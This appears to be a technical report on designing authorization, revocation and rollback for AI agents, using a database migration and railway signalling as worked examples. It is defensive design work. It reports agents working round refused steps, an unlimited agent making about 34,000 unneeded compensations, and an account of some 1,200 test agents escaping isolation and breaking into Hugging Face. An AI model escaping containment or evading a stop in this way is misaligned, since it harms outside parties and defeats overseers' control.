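With the check, none of the 12 publications whose approval had been silently revoked reached production, while all 12 with a valid approval did. After being refused, the agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had used the status command before trying to publish.

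The recovery is encouraging, but the instructions had told the agents exactly what to do. In the migration, the reviewer could also specify in advance that the agent should keep the old database live and report back if the switch loses its approval. Without that instruction, the agent might look for another way to finish. Qwen and Gemma add little evidence either way, since they published in only 2 of their 32 runs and usually failed for other reasons.

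In timed tests, CommitGate took only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler program enforcing the same policy. That difference doesn't include the time both programs spend checking. The complete process, with separate approval and data services, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would still be unnoticeable in a traffic switch. But if a copying step made a million separate writes, checking them one after another at 50 milliseconds each would take about 14 hours, so the company would have to check larger batches.

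### How narrowly to define the premises

A premise must cover enough to catch stale permission, but covering too much causes needless refusals. In a LangChain test, approval depended on the version of a whole ticket. When someone edited a field the agent had never read, the version went up and the service refused a change that the edit did not affect. In another set of tests, checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless cases, while checks based on a version number for the entire service allowed none.

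An agent can make its own approval stale. All five models at least once sent two changes together that a person had approved when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer matched. Without protection, LangChain carried out both changes. The full check refused the second.

This would be a constant nuisance in a grant covering several steps. If approval of the copying depended on the new database being unchanged, the agent's first write would invalidate the rest of step 2. The premise should instead be that nobody except the agent has changed the new database since the step began. For the traffic switch, the premise should be that the customer records in the two databases still match, so an unrelated change to a report does not stop the switch.

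The traffic switch has a further difficulty because the router makes the change but cannot lock the databases that hold the records while it does so. The company could block writes to the old database before the final comparison and keep them blocked until the switch is complete. Customers would be unable to place orders for a few minutes, but no order could make the comparison out of date.

### Permission that expires

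The same problem occurs when approvals are stored in one service and the data in another. The data service can lock its own records, but it cannot prevent someone from withdrawing an approval in the other service just before the write.

Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of dealing with this in 300 runs, using separate services for approvals and tickets. Every run of the same case with the same method had the same outcome:

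| What happened to the approval | No check | Check of the ticket version | Approval reread without a lock | Expiring reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | Change made | Change made | Change made | Change made |
| Someone withdrew it before the check | Change made | Change made | Refused | Refused |
| Someone withdrew it just after the check | Change made | Change made | Change made | Refused |

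Checking the ticket version does nothing here because the ticket never changes. Rereading the approval helps only if the withdrawal comes before the rereading.

An expiring reservation works more like a railway's electric token. After confirming that the justification is valid, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact effect on one version of the data, with an expiry time and a number that works only once. The data service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change.

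The data service can still accept a reservation after the approval has been withdrawn. In a scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock and set the reservation to expire at tick 12. The approval was withdrawn at tick 11, but the data service accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. The 300 runs above did not test this case, because every withdrawal came before the reservation was issued.

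The expiry time limits how long the window can last, after allowing for error in the two services' clocks. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the maximum difference between either clock and true time. Suppose the approval service issues the reservation at true time T₁ and the data service uses it at true time T₂.

- The approval service's clock reads at most T₁ + ε, so the expiry time it writes down is at most T₁ + ε + τ.
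- The data service's clock reads at least T₂ − ε, and it accepts the reservation only if that reading is no later than the expiry time.

Therefore T₂ − ε ≤ T₁ + ε + τ, which gives

T₂ − T₁ ≤ τ + 2ε

With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, the effect can occur no later than 11 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. The worst case occurs when the approval clock is half a second fast and the data clock is half a second slow. Unless the maximum clock error is known, the expiry time can't guarantee a latest time for the effect.

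A system can avoid the window by asking the approval service again at the moment of use. CONTINUITY, a design by Zheng and Yang, does this to check whether the approval has been withdrawn. But when Santos-Grueiro tried it on the ticket example, it accepted a permit issued for version 7 of the ticket after the ticket had reached version 8. The check covers only the approval, so the application has to verify the data separately. Closing the window across two services also requires them to coordinate every write, so a fault in either can hold up the other.

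### How long permission should last

A short lifetime gives withdrawn approvals less time to do harm, but some valid reservations run out before anyone can use them. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 programs sending requests at once. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded:

| Lifetime | Separate records, desktop computer | Separate records, cloud | Same record, desktop computer |
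|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0% | – | 0% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.13% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 300 milliseconds | – | 99.95% | – |
| 1 second | 98.69% | 100% | 6.25% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | – | 6.25% |

The large difference at 100 milliseconds came mainly from how the test programs ran. On the desktop, all 16 programs shared one process, and a typical request waited 342 milliseconds between receiving its reservation and using it. In the cloud, each program had its own process, and the wait was about 21 milliseconds. A company therefore has to measure the delay in its own system before choosing a reservation lifetime.

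The last column levels off at 6.25%, or 1 in 16. When all the programs want to change the same record, the first successful change creates a new version and makes the other 15 reservations out of date. A longer reservation lifetime doesn't help, because the other programs still have to read the new version and ask again.

The other side of the trade-off depends on how often people change their minds. Suppose reviewers withdraw approvals for work like the migration at random, about once every 100 hours. If an approval lasts 12 hours with no further check, the chance of a withdrawal in that time is 1 − e^(−12/100), or about 11%. For a 10-second reservation, the chance is about 1 in 36,000.

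The migration can use both a long grant and short-lived reservations. The grant for steps 1 to 3 runs from 09:00 to 21:00 on Friday, because a person cannot approve the work again every few seconds. Each important effect can also require its own reservation, which the approval service issues only if the grant is still live. The reviewer then gives permission once, but a withdrawal takes effect within seconds for anything that has not already happened.

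### Timers on European trains

The European train control system also lets a railway put time limits on a movement authority. The authority can consist of several sections of track, each with its own timer. If a timer runs out before the train reaches a set point, the onboard computer moves the end of the authority back to the start of that section. The railway must keep the section reserved until the timer is certain to have expired, and can then give it to another train. Another timer can cover the overlap beyond the end of the authority, which the railway may release once the train has had time to stop.

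These timers have the same purpose as an expiring reservation. Without them, a train that had lost contact could keep an old permission indefinitely, and the railway could never safely reuse the track. Both systems must also allow for the two sides measuring time differently.

A train's section timer stops once the train passes a set point. The train then keeps its permission for that section however slowly it travels, since revoking permission for track it is already on would make no sense. A reservation for a single database write has no such stage, because the write happens either in full or not at all.

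A longer step, like a train's movement, can still be under way when its permission expires. Suppose the copying in step 2 starts at 20:30 on Friday and takes an hour, but the grant expires at 21:00. The procedure described earlier checks the expiry date before every call, so it would stop the agent halfway. This is acceptable for copying, since customers are still using the old database and the agent can resume when someone renews the grant. Stopping the traffic switch halfway, however, could leave customers divided between the two databases. For that step, the company should follow the train's rule and let the agent finish after the grant expires, provided it started before then.

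That choice means a reviewer who withdraws approval during the switch will have to wait for it to finish, so the company should make such steps as short as it can. Nobody has tested the railway's timer rule on agents, so its fit here is an inference from how trains and agents can stop.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of commit-time authorization with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If a record of changes starts empty and every change goes through the check, each change in the record had a valid justification when it happened. Lean also verified the τ + 2ε bound and the rule that a reservation works only once.

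The proofs depend on several conditions:

- Every protected effect goes through the service that makes the check.
- The check and the effect form one indivisible operation.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to the approval.
- The services that supply the facts report them honestly and never use the same reference number for two justifications.
- For reservations, the clocks stay within the stated error.

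Santos-Grueiro also showed that an unauthorised change can go through if an agent can write to the data by another route, or if the system relies on a check from before a withdrawal. An incomplete policy has the same result even when the software works perfectly. If nobody lists "the copies still match" as a premise of the traffic switch, the service will approve the switch even if the copies differ.

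The condition about honest services requires each justification to record the version of the data at which someone gave the approval, taken from the approval service's own records. Neither of Santos-Grueiro's systems with separate services fully meets this condition. In one, the version comes from what the agent observed. The test fixed that version to match the approval, but a real agent could report a different one. Lean also checked a mathematical model that leaves out crashes, not the Python programs that ran in the tests.

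Shu, who designed a rival system called CONTINUITY, built a version of commit-time authorization from the published description and reports that 44.5% of that version's commits were invalid in a set of attacks, compared with none for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's version used a different policy and a different final service, and that the attacks tested extra requirements, such as where information had come from. The attacks were also CONTINUITY's own, so its perfect score is not surprising. Shu's result still matters to anyone who plans to build such a check from the paper, because a competent outsider tried to do so and got something much weaker.

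In the migration, the requirement that every effect go through the check is the condition most likely to fail. The router may have a web page where an engineer can change its settings by hand, and the old database may accept a deletion from anyone with an administrator's account. The proof would not apply to the traffic switch or the deletion until the company closed those routes to the agent or put the same check on them.

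## Withdrawing permission from an agent already under way

A check at the commit point blocks an effect that is no longer approved. The company cannot use this check to determine when someone else can safely use the databases, because a call the agent sent before the withdrawal may still be on its way. Withdrawing a grant before the agent has used it up is called revocation, the same word ERA's *Revocation of MA* uses for withdrawing a movement authority (MA).

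Suppose a train is running at 144 km/h, or 40 metres per second, and its emergency brakes slow it by 0.8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, which gives 40²/(2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres. Now suppose the signaller puts a signal back to red when the train is 400 metres away. Even if the driver brakes instantly, the train passes the signal about 11 seconds later at about 110 km/h. It then needs another 600 metres to stop, on track it no longer has permission to use.

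### Why a cancelled route stays locked

If cancelling a route unlocked it immediately, the points beyond the signal could move during those 11 seconds. Approach locking prevents this. The signal turns red as soon as the signaller cancels the route, but the points stay locked if a train may already be too close to stop. The interlocking releases them only when the train has stopped or a timer has run out.

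The timer has to run long enough for the train either to stop or to pass the signal. If the train stops before the signal, it no longer needs the points. If it passes the signal, the track circuits detect it on the route and keep the points locked. Ordinary brakes slow the train by 0.5 metres per second every second and take 80 seconds to stop it, so the timer must run longer than that to allow for the driver's reaction.

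### Asking a train to stop short

A railway that controls trains by radio can first ask whether a train can give up part of its authority, a procedure called cooperative shortening in EU Rail's technical draft. The control centre proposes a nearer end for the authority, and the onboard computer calculates whether the train can still stop there. If the train can, the computer accepts the new end; otherwise it refuses and keeps the old authority. A refusal is safe because the railway keeps the whole original stretch reserved until it receives an answer.

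An emergency stop applies whether or not the train can stop in time. Jost's forum post about a railway data format, *Definition of Emergency Stop Area for railML 3.3* (2023), distinguishes a conditional stop, which applies only if the front of the train has not yet reached the danger area, from an unconditional stop, which applies wherever the train is. ERA's *Emergency stop order* defines such an order as one to brake with maximum force until the train stops.

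For the train in the example, which needs 1,600 metres with ordinary brakes and 1,000 with emergency brakes, the choices work out like this:

| New stopping point | Request to shorten | Conditional emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 metres ahead | Accepted | Train stops in time with ordinary brakes |
| 1,200 metres ahead | Refused | Train stops in time with emergency brakes |
| 700 metres ahead | Refused | Train overruns by 300 metres |
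| Already behind the train's front | Refused | No effect |

An unconditional stop would always halt the train 1,000 metres ahead, which could be the wrong place. A train that has already passed a damaged bridge, for example, should usually keep going.

After an emergency stop, the signaller must both revoke the stop order and authorise the driver to restart, according to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a section of its handbook for drivers. Revoking the order alone does not restore the train's earlier permission. Where national rules require a train to be at a standstill before the signaller changes its route, the signaller orders the driver to remain at a standstill and, if necessary, to delete any authority still stored on board.

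Europe's Rail's working draft *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026) lets the signaller choose a new stopping point anywhere between the front of the train and the current end of its authority. Emergency braking has its own drawbacks, so the draft requires commands that keep forced emergency braking to a minimum. It also requires the system to offer as few commands as possible, so that the signaller is less likely to pick the wrong one.

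A second draft, *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (Europe's Rail, 2026), covers dangers whose exact location is unknown. The signaller draws an area on a screen, and one action slows or stops every connected train in or approaching it. Emergency braking can damage heavy freight trains and makes restarting slower, so drivers keep control as long as they brake promptly. Trains without an authority from the control system might not receive the command, and the signaller has to contact their drivers one by one.

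Safety reviewers objected that drawing an area takes time in an emergency, and suggested preparing areas in advance. They also asked whether the signaller must check that every train has stopped, for instance when radio interference prevents a train from confirming the new limit. The draft does not answer this question, and until someone does, the railway cannot assume that a train has received a command sent to it.

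### When a new restriction meets an existing permission

Sometimes the signaller needs to restrict a section of track rather than a particular train, for example to close a line for repairs. EU Rail's technical draft calls this a usage restriction and provides two ways to create one.

A request for a restriction succeeds only if no train already holds an authority that would break it. Otherwise the protection system rejects the request, and the signaller can either wait until the train has left the area or arrange to shorten its authority cooperatively. This suits planned repairs, which can usually wait a few minutes.

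A demand takes effect even if it conflicts with an existing permission. It is meant for immediate dangers, such as an avalanche detected by a sensor. The system refuses any new permission that would break the restriction and marks the restriction as partially activated. It then shortens the authorities of trains that already hold conflicting permissions or orders an emergency stop. It marks the restriction as fully activated only when no conflict remains. The draft leaves the choice of reaction in each situation to later specifications.

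The partial state is the useful part for software, because a screen with only "allowed" and "blocked" would show a worker that the track was closed while a train was still approaching. The restriction must also survive a restart of the protection system, since a crash would otherwise reopen the line.

### Revoking an agent's grant

Nobody has tested these railway commands on agents, but the migration needs similar choices. Suppose the reviewer discovers during step 2 that the company isn't allowed to send some of the records to the new database's outside host. Telling the agent to stop is worth doing, since most agents in the tests described earlier responded to a notice. But the withdrawal must also reach the service that applies the effect, here the new database, or a write that has already left the agent will still go through.

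The procedure for revoking a grant could be:

```
revoke(grant, new_limit):
    grant.limit = new_limit
    save the change so that a restart cannot undo it
    issue no more reservations for the withdrawn steps
    tell the agent, its sub-agents and any queue holding its jobs
    for each target of the withdrawn steps:
        wait until every pending call on it has finished,
            expired or been cancelled
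        release the target
```

The waiting loop serves the same purpose as approach locking. Suppose each batch of copied records needs a reservation that expires after 60 seconds, and both services' clocks are always accurate to within half a second. The billing agent is waiting to write its invoices to the new database.

1. At 14:00:00 by its own clock, the approval service issues a reservation that expires at 14:01:00. Its clock is half a second fast, so the true time is 13:59:59.5.
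2. The reviewer immediately revokes the grant, and the approval service issues no more reservations.
3. The database's clock is half a second slow. It therefore accepts the old reservation until the true time is 14:01:00.5.
4. By then, the approval service's clock reads 14:01:01, and the service can release the database.

The billing agent must wait 61 seconds, the reservation's lifetime plus twice the clock error. If the reviewer had revoked the grant 20 seconds after the reservation went out, the agent would have had 41 seconds left to wait. The database can shorten the wait by confirming that it has cancelled the reservation or finished the write, just as proof that a train has stopped lets the interlocking release a route early.

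The 61 seconds cover only the time until the database accepts the last write. If an accepted batch can take another two minutes to finish, the billing agent must wait up to 181 seconds. If a call has no expiry time and nobody can find out what happened to it, no wait is long enough, and the database must stay reserved until someone checks.

The company also has to decide whether to interrupt a step that has already started:

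| Step under way | Result of stopping halfway | Sensible command |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Copy the data | An incomplete copy that no customer uses | Stop at once |
| 4. Switch the traffic | Customers divided between two databases | Finish, then go no further |
| 5. Email the customers | Some customers not informed | Stop at once |
| 6. Delete the old database | Some data may survive | Stop at once |

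Step 4 can follow the rule already suggested for a grant that expires during the switch, which works much like a conditional stop. The reviewer should choose these commands when issuing the grant, because there may be no time to think later.

The railway distinction between a request and a demand also applies to agents. If the database administrator wants to block writes for routine maintenance, the system can refuse until the migration agent's grant no longer covers writing. If the administrator finds that records are leaking, the block should apply to new calls immediately, but the system should show the block as partial until the last pending call has ended.

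### Sub-agents and queued jobs

An agent can also hand work to other agents. Suppose the migration agent starts four sub-agents, each copying a quarter of the tables. If it gives each one its own access token, stopping the migration agent leaves four valid tokens in use. A safer design gives each sub-agent a grant that refers to the migration agent's grant, and the database checks that the migration agent's grant is still valid, so revoking that grant stops all five agents.

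A sub-agent working through an outside contractor's system may not be subject to that check, like a train running without an authority from the control system. The company needs a list of such sub-agents and must contact whoever runs them.

Queues cause trouble because they keep working after the agent has stopped. Suppose the agent puts 40,000 customer emails in a queue that sends 20 per second. Five minutes later, the reviewer notices a mistake in the text and revokes the grant. By then the queue has sent 6,000 emails. If the program that sends them treats everything in the queue as approved, the other 34,000 will go out over the next 28 minutes. If it checks the grant before each email, it will stop almost immediately.

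A job scheduled for the following day is easier to overlook, because nothing is running when the reviewer revokes the grant. It needs the same check when it starts. The company should also remove it from the schedule, in case someone later gives the agent a new grant that allows it.

### Continuing a grant only while the evidence supports it

Mehdi Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) proposes a way to invalidate queued work without finding every item. In its example, a trading agent's order enters a queue under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version number changes to 42. The last check before the trade rejects the order because it belongs to version 41. The system can reconsider the order only with a complete new authorisation.

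The version number is called the authority epoch. ACCA recalculates what an agent may do from the evidence that currently supports its authority. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a test shows that the migration's comparison tool works on tables with up to 10 million rows. The result remains valid, but it does not apply to a table with 50 million.

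The evidence that counts supports claims, such as that the comparison is reliable. A policy turns these claims into permissions, which cannot exceed the limit set by the person or organisation that authorised the agent. The epoch goes up by one when a recalculation changes the permissions, and otherwise stays the same. A separate version number can cover conditions that affect only a particular action.

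Unlike ordinary revocation, this doesn't require anyone to withdraw permission. Severe market disruption could reduce the trading agent's authority even if its model, tools and credentials had not changed. The authority can recover when better evidence arrives. The epoch then advances to 43, so an order from epoch 41 remains invalid even if the agent has regained exactly the authority it had then. Railways similarly require a new authorisation after an emergency stop.

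However, a single epoch also invalidates work that is still acceptable. If the migration agent loses its permission to send emails, the change invalidates its queued copying too. That matters little if software can authorise the copying again, but a lot if a person has to.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios in which a trading system sent orders to a simulated broker. They covered:

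- refusing anything not expressly permitted
- reducing and restoring authority as evidence changed
- applying different policies to the same situation
- leaving authority alone when a change did not matter
- rejecting stale orders before they reached the broker

These tests show that the program follows its own rules in one field, but not how often real evidence would reveal a danger in time or whether the method prevents harm in other fields. Shajari acknowledges that the tests cover only one field and that there is no general guarantee. Shajari also designed the system being tested. As with commit-time authorization, the protection against stale actions depends on how the final service makes the change.

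### Who may stop an agent

Someone must have the power to revoke a grant and know when to use it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button is useless without rules establishing what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

Railway law has long dealt with parts of this problem. A British act of 1868, which Perez cites, required long-distance passenger trains to give passengers a way to alert the crew, and set a fine for using it without good cause. The person in charge must also be able to act on an alarm, and in 1893 the United States Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

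Perez calls the railway a networked stop because halting one train affects others and someone has to coordinate the result. Agents add a further difficulty because they may be able to work around the controls meant to stop them, whereas a train resists stopping only through its momentum.

Perez supports this with an incident from July 2026. During a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. The incident shows why the service under threat must be able to refuse an agent without waiting for the agent's owner, although escaping isolation is not quite the same as resisting an order to stop.

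Training an agent to obey may not be enough. Perez reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. A large enough reward for finishing the task could outweigh any penalty for disobeying. The designer would have to rank obedience above every other goal, and the surrounding systems would still have to handle the shutdown safely. Perez therefore favours permissions and outside controls that do not rely on the agent's cooperation.

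Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, there was mostly no technical means of stopping agents and physical systems. In cases such as fraud and deepfakes, the problem was mostly that nobody had clear legal authority to act. The 80% is not an estimate of how often companies fail to stop agents, because the collection covers many kinds of AI and includes only reported incidents.

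Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI, of which seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could restart. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, and that organisations using them suspend use when they have reason to think there is a serious risk. It does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

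Perez proposes three measures to make stopping possible:

- a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every place where someone could halt it
- an emergency power for public authorities to order a stop at the level of the computing infrastructure
- a legal right for supervising authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence they need

For the migration, the duty would cover the harness, the approval service, the databases and the router. The company should test each stop and name someone on shift who is authorized to use it. Giving everyone that power may not be enough. Perez recounts that in February 2026, people walked past a man caught in an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man later died.

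A company also needs to be able to stop one agent without stopping others. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, a company that cannot tell one agent's calls from another's might have to shut down its billing agent to stop an agent running a migration. Giving each agent its own account avoids this problem.

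Perez also expects some stops to fail or come too late, and proposes backup channels along with measures to contain and repair the damage. If the approval service is down, for example, the database administrator should still be able to disable the migration account directly.

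## Undoing what was done under an earlier permission

Revoking a grant stops the agent but leaves its earlier effects in place. If the reviewer halts the migration after step 4, customers are still using the new database, and the company has to decide whether to move them back to the old one.

A train that has gone too far needs permission to reverse, because the railway releases the track behind a train as it moves forward and another train may already have permission to use it. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), part of the British rule book, lets a train return to a platform it has overrun only if the signaller agrees and the train is no more than 400 metres past it. An engineering train that works partway along a section also needs the signaller's permission to go back to the end where it entered. Sydney Trains' *NTR 424 Propelling rail traffic* (2025) lets a train that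 has completely overrun a platform between yards set back only under a Special Proceed Authority.

A return movement can have its own limit. Under an earlier edition of RSSB's *Wrong-direction movements*, if the train's destination was hard to identify, the signaller first authorised the driver to go only as far as an easily recognisable place. The driver then asked for further instructions.

A derailment in June 2025 shows why going back can be more dangerous than going forward. A passenger train broke down at Bletchley, and its driver could move it only from the cab at the other end. A stranded maintenance vehicle blocked the normal way out, so the signallers planned to send the empty train along a line meant for traffic in the opposite direction. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026), the official investigation, explains that the signalling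 system had no route in that direction, so it checked nothing.

The shift manager, who had 27 years' experience, chose to move the train across at points where trains cannot change lines. One signaller doubted the plan but agreed to it after a colleague also thought it looked right. All three missed the gap that the screen showed in the train's path at those points. The train derailed there at 15 mph, but nobody was hurt.

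The signallers did have a checklist, called a route card, for the path the train had taken into the platform. Experienced signallers often read such a card in reverse for a movement like this, but nobody thought of it that day. RAIB adds that the technique has its own risks, because equipment such as a level crossing may need special arrangements.

The same reasoning should apply to agents, though this is an inference. Undoing the migration would take a series of new actions, and the reviewer who allowed the agent to write to the new database did not also allow it to delete anything there. Engineers also tend to build checks for making a change rather than reversing it. The locking table for the two agents, for example, has no row for switching the traffic back.

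### What a rollback restores

Rollback can mean several things, and confusing them is dangerous. The harness can save and later reload a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's conversation, notes and working state. If it reloads a checkpoint from before step 4, the agent has no record of switching the traffic, but the router still sends customers to the new database.

Restoring the router's old settings would send customers back to the old database, but any orders they had placed in the meantime would be missing from it. Someone has to copy those orders across first. This is compensation, a new action meant to cancel an earlier effect. A half-finished workflow may need several such actions in the right order.

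Other effects, such as the emails in step 5, are outside the company's systems, so restoring a checkpoint or a database backup cannot undo them.

### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for undoing long tasks, which they called a saga. An ordinary database transaction either happens completely or leaves no trace, and the database typically locks the records involved until the transaction finishes. That works for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but not for a migration that takes two days.

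A saga divides the task into smaller transactions. Each one takes effect as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensation. Let T₁ to Tₙ be the steps and C₁ to Cₙ their compensations. If step j fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the migration, traffic has to leave the new database before anyone removes its records.

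Other programs can see and use a saga's results even though those results may still be undone. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) accepts this drawback when it applies sagas to AI agents. In the main alternative, every participant confirms that it is ready before any change becomes final, but the paper points out that this needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

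Suppose the reviewer has extended the limit to step 5. The agent switches the traffic on Saturday night and starts emailing 40,000 customers, but the mail service fails after 6,000 messages. By then, customers have placed 300 orders in the new database. The compensations would be:

| Step | State when the mail service fails | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Email the customers | 6,000 emails sent | Send 6,000 corrections |
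| 4. Switch the traffic | Customers on the new database, with 300 new orders | Pause ordering, copy the 300 orders to the old database, switch back |
| 3. Compare the copies | Nothing changed | None |
| 2. Copy the data | Customer records in the new database | Remove those records only |
| 1. Read the structure | Nothing changed | None |

The formula would leave out the corrections. It is based on the assumption that a failed step leaves nothing behind, so after the failure at step 5, compensation starts with C₄. A batch of emails can fail after some have been sent, so the company should treat each email as a separate step. The failure then comes at the 6,001st email, and each of the 6,000 before it has a compensation.

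Strict reverse order also sends the correction emails too early. If 6,000 customers hear in a second email that the move is off, and the attempt to switch back then fails, that email will be wrong. The corrections should go last because they depend on whether the switch back succeeds.

The compensation for step 2 should remove only the copied records. Deleting the whole new database would be simpler, but it would also destroy the company's invoice archive.

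In this case the company probably shouldn't go back. Nothing is wrong with the new database, and sending the other 34,000 emails when the mail service recovers would cause less trouble than undoing everything. To do that, the company needs a reliable list of who has already received one. Going back makes sense if the fault lies in an earlier step, for example if the copy contains damaged records.

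### Who writes the compensations

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It finds that this research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". Because the survey is mainly about what agents retain, it is only indirect evidence about undoing payments or deletions.

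Common security software isn't designed to undo actions either. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that existing policy engines return "allow" or "deny" for each request and cannot order the rollback of an effect that has already happened. They also evaluate each request independently. An engine that keeps no record of what it allowed earlier would have no way to identify which actions to reverse.

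Tallam proposes adding six responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, and roll back. A test program for the core of this design makes its decisions in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with working agents. Deciding to roll back is also easier than doing it, because someone still has to supply the actions that carry out the rollback.

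SagaLLM has a language model write the compensations, the actions that undo earlier steps, while it builds the workflow. STRATUS, which repairs faults in running computer systems, groups its changes into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. According to Kang and colleagues, its undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them depending on a measure of the fault's severity.

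The newest of the three is RAC, described in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026). It sits between an existing agent and its tools and writes every tool call to a lasting log. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for every completed call, newest first.

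To undo an action, RAC must identify the tool that reverses it. The agent's developer can specify which tool undoes which, or a tool's author can put this in the tool's description. For example, a tool that books flights might be paired with one that cancels them, and RAC would take the confirmation number for the cancellation from the original booking. If nobody has specified a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

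| | SagaLLM | STRATUS | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the compensation | Language model | Undo agent, from its stack of actions | Developer or tool author, otherwise a language model |
| When it is chosen | While building the workflow | During the repair | Before the run, or when the rollback starts |
| Contents of the log | Data, inputs and results, the model's reasoning, and which steps depend on which | Checkpoints and actions taken | Every tool call, with its inputs, result and status |

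For the migration, a pair written in advance is the safest choice, because the reviewer can read it before extending the limit. SagaLLM's record of dependencies would also help, since it shows which later steps relied on a faulty one. A severity measure like the one in STRATUS could detect a rise in failed orders after the traffic switch, but not a wrong date in an email.

### How well the systems undo their work

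Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, with a plain agent built using the LangGraph toolkit, and with the same agent given recovery instructions in its prompt. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to make it run, so its scores may partly reflect their repairs.

The first tests used the customer service tasks of τ²-bench. A system succeeded if it either finished the task or declined it without leaving unwanted effects. RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs, and SagaLLM did equally well. The plain agent succeeded in 82% of runs on airline tasks, 90% on retail tasks and 45% on telecoms tasks.

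RAC actually completed 99% of the telecoms tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, so nearly all of SagaLLM's successes there came from declining the work. RAC took longer on these tasks, at 58 seconds against 32, and used 76% more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Perera and colleagues nevertheless state that RAC was faster and cheaper on them.

On five planning problems whose descriptions listed what might go wrong, the plain agent succeeded in all 15 runs. RAC did too in the main results, though a later table shows it succeeding only once in three runs on one problem. The plain agent used about 10,000 tokens per problem, RAC 15,000 and SagaLLM 133,000. An agent that is told which failures to expect may not need a separate recovery system.

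The researchers then added three problems with failures that the agent had not been told about. In the last one, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. The table shows successes out of three:

| Failure | Model | Plain agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine breaks down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
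| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine breaks down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third booking fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best overall, but much of its advantage came from retrying and from handling breakdowns. Only the flight problem clearly requires undoing several completed steps, and RAC succeeded in just two of its six runs. It failed every run with the stronger model, and Perera and colleagues attribute those failures to hallucination. They had a language model find the compensations in these tests and report no results for the flight problem with compensation pairs written by hand, so it is unclear whether handwritten pairs would have prevented the failures.

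An agent can also undo far more than necessary. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent breakdown, it went through ten rounds of replanning, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. If those had been real refunds or cancellations, each would have taken effect without anyone's approval. A grant to undo an action therefore needs a budget, just as the original grant does.

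Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method alongside POLAR, their own scheme for scoring reversibility. Average task success rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in 11, by as much as 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that adding compensations to an agent can interfere with its ordinary work.

### When a compensation fails or doesn't exist

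If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as a print command, have no opposite. An error every time an agent printed something would be a nuisance. But sending an email can't be undone either. Unless someone had registered sending a correction as the compensation, RAC could undo the migration, skip the 6,000 emails and report a complete rollback. When a tool might have a lasting effect, it is safer to stop and ask a person.

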